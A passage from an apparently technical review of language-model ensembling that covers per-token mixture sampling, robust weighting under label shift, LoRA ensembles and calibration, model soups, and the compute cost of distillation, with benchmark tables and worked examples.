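| GSM8K | 57.9 | 50.8 | 62.8 | 61.3 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | 69.6 | 65.3 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 64.0 |

Taking the product or the minimum beat the better prompt on four tasks, while averaging beat it on none. The gain on GSM8K depends on Phi-4, since Qwen lost 6 to 8 points on that task. Phi-4 scored only 15.4% with its better prompt, probably because of its answer format. Combining different models also helped on several tasks, but none of the tests involves a distribution shift.

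### One model per token

Averaging k generators normally takes k passes per token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, showed that one pass is enough if the system samples its tokens. At each step, the system picks model i with probability λᵢ and samples the next token from that model alone. The probability of a token y is then λ₁p₁(y) + … + λₖpₖ(y), the same as under the averaged distribution. In the city example, this method gives San Jose a 25% probability, as token-by-token averaging does.

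Each model keeps a cache of its intermediate results for the text so far. A model that was skipped for several steps must first process the tokens it missed, but this takes only one pass, which lasts about as long as generating a single token. With three 7-billion-parameter models, the method produced 46 tokens per second, compared with 17 when all three ran in turn, 32 when they ran in parallel on separate processors, and 55 for a single model. The method saves time, but all three models must stay in memory and each still processes nearly all of the text.

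The shortcut of running one model picked at random fails when the system takes the most probable token. Suppose one model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. B has the highest average, at 40%, but neither model ranks it first, so taking the top token from either model never gives B. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, and ordinary classification therefore need all k passes.

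Fu and colleagues report that both ways of averaging two Mistral-based models scored about 78.8% on ARC, against 73.4% for the better model. Sampling whole answers from an average of the two models' distributions could not produce that gain. The gain may come from averaging token by token, or from keeping only the models' most probable tokens. They report scores at the best weights found in a grid search, which may inflate the gains.

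### Eight models and a changing mix of labels

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) tested ensembling directly under distribution shift in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*. They prompted eight language models with about 4 to 24 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them, and averaged their label probabilities on SST-5, which grades film reviews from very negative to very positive, and TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need. They kept the source of the test texts the same but raised the share of the hardest class in eleven steps until the test contained nothing else.

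The proposed method (RSE) chooses the models' weights so that error grows slowly as the label mix changes:

1. Measure the current ensemble's error rⱼ on each class j of a labelled calibration set.
2. Multiply the usual share of each class by exp(rⱼ/κ) and rescale the shares to add up to 1. This gives a difficult label mix. The factor κ measures how fast error can grow with distance from the usual mix.
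3. Find new weights that reduce the error on that mix without moving far from the old ones, then repeat.

If two classes are equally common, their errors are 0.2 and 0.8, and κ = 0.6, then step 2 makes the harder class 73% of the mix. The table compares accuracy with no shift, accuracy on the hardest class alone, and average accuracy over all eleven levels.

| Method | SST-5, no shift | SST-5, hardest class | SST-5, mean | TREC, no shift | TREC, hardest class | TREC, mean |
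|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ensemble | 52.1 | 25.1 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 67.4 |
| Best single model without shift | 52.9 | 26.9 | 35.9 | 77.2 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| Best single model on average | 48.8 | 35.2 | 39.9 | 76.5 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| RSE | 48.0 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 77.6 | 72.0 | 74.1 |

The uniform ensemble of eight models did worse under shift than the single model that was best on unshifted data. The test disadvantages the ensemble by design, because the hardest class is the one on which the eight models do worst on average. Similarly, on challenge sets, ensembles of inference models still relied on the shortcuts their members shared.

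RSE clearly beat every single model on TREC. On SST-5, it beat the best single model by only 0.4 points on average, and it scored 4.1 points below the uniform ensemble when there was no shift. Both tests also fit the method's assumption that only the label proportions change.

RSE gained less on two natural shifts. On CivilComments, where models detect toxic comments about different demographic groups, RSE scored 72.1% and the best single model 71.6%. On each method's worst group, RSE scored 59.7% and the best single model, Phi-3.5-mini, 58.6%. On HuffPost, Cetinkaya and colleagues fitted the weights on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on those from 2016 to 2018. RSE scored 78.8% and the best single model 78.2%. Their comparisons on these two datasets do not include the uniform ensemble.

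In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried several methods of training the members of a language model ensemble to differ from one another. None of the resulting ensembles clearly predicted OOD text better than an ordinary ensemble of separately initialised models.

### LoRA ensembles and calibration

An ensemble that adds little accuracy can still give more realistic confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts N answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its mean confidence:

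calibration error = Σ (size of group/N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%.

In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) made ensembles practical for large models by using small LoRA adapters. LLaMA-13B takes up 25 GB, while one adapter takes up 30 MB and loads in a tenth of a second. They trained five adapters from different random starting values on each of six multiple-choice datasets. Averaging the adapters' predictions usually improved both accuracy and calibration on in-distribution data, even when the individual adapters were already regularized to limit how far training could change them.

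Ensembling helps less reliably when the test data differ from the training data. In the OpenBookQA experiments, output ensembles of LoRA models gained almost no accuracy on harder science questions and other subjects. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested adapters for a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The ensemble had the lowest calibration error on familiar data, but on X-rays from another collection it was no better calibrated than one pass through a single adapter. Accuracy on that collection ranged from 52% to 92% depending on the seed, and the ensemble was less accurate than the best adapter.

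Temperature scaling worked better on the new X-rays, cutting the calibration error to 3.6%, compared with about 10% to 13% for a single adapter without it. The method divides a model's raw scores by one constant, which changes its confidence but not its top answer. However, fitting the constant seems to have used 129 labelled examples from the new collection, and a team facing an unknown source would not have such examples.

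An ensemble becomes less confident when its members disagree, which helps its calibration. If one model is 99% sure of "yes" and another is 99% sure of "no", their ensemble gives each answer 50%. A soup makes a single prediction, so disagreement between the models averaged into it does not directly lower its confidence. This fits the CLIP experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, where ensembling 20 models improved calibration and souping them did not. Checkpoint averaging has given mixed results for language models. It brought RoBERTa's probabilities closer to human judgements on natural language inference but made Llama-2 more overconfident on ARC.

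A single training run can also supply an ensemble. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits a LoRA update into rank-one parts and learns a probability of switching each part on. At inference, it samples ten combinations of parts and averages their predictions. This saves training runs and storage but still takes ten forward passes. *Bayesian-LoRA* takes about 1.2 times as much training as ordinary LoRA and reports up to 84% lower calibration error.

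### What k models cost

The table compares five versions of a 13-billion-parameter model, using the sizes that Wang and colleagues give.

| Method | Storage for weights | Inference passes | Extra training after the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output ensemble, full fine-tuning | 125 GB | 5 | None |
| Output ensemble, LoRA | 25.15 GB | 5 | None |
| One random model per token | Same as the ensemble | 1 per token, plus catching up | None |
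| Model soup | 25 GB | 1 | None |
| Distilled student of the same size | 25 GB | 1 | One run |

Sequential Monte Carlo takes much longer because it runs the models on every partial answer. On the JSON task, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per example, compared with 4.62 seconds with two prompts and ten partial answers. Combining models that use different tokens took 76 to 155 seconds. Chan and colleagues did not compare this with using the same time to generate many answers from one model and taking the most common.

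When runs share a base model and a task, a soup is worth trying first because it takes the least compute. If it matches the ensemble on validation data, the ensemble's extra forward passes add little accuracy, though the ensemble may still be better calibrated. If the weights do not average well, or the models have different bases, distillation can transfer part of the ensemble's gain to a single model. For natural language inference models tested on new genres, students distilled from seven teachers beat students distilled from one.

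Distilling an ensemble into a single student model saves compute if the system will handle enough inputs. Suppose five teachers label 100,000 texts and a student the size of one teacher trains on them three times. A training pass takes about as much compute as three inference passes, so distillation takes the equivalent of 500,000 + 900,000 = 1.4 million inference passes. The ensemble needs four more passes per input than the student, so distillation saves compute overall after 350,000 inputs. Below that volume, the ensemble uses less compute, and it is worth running if its answers are better than those of the best single model.
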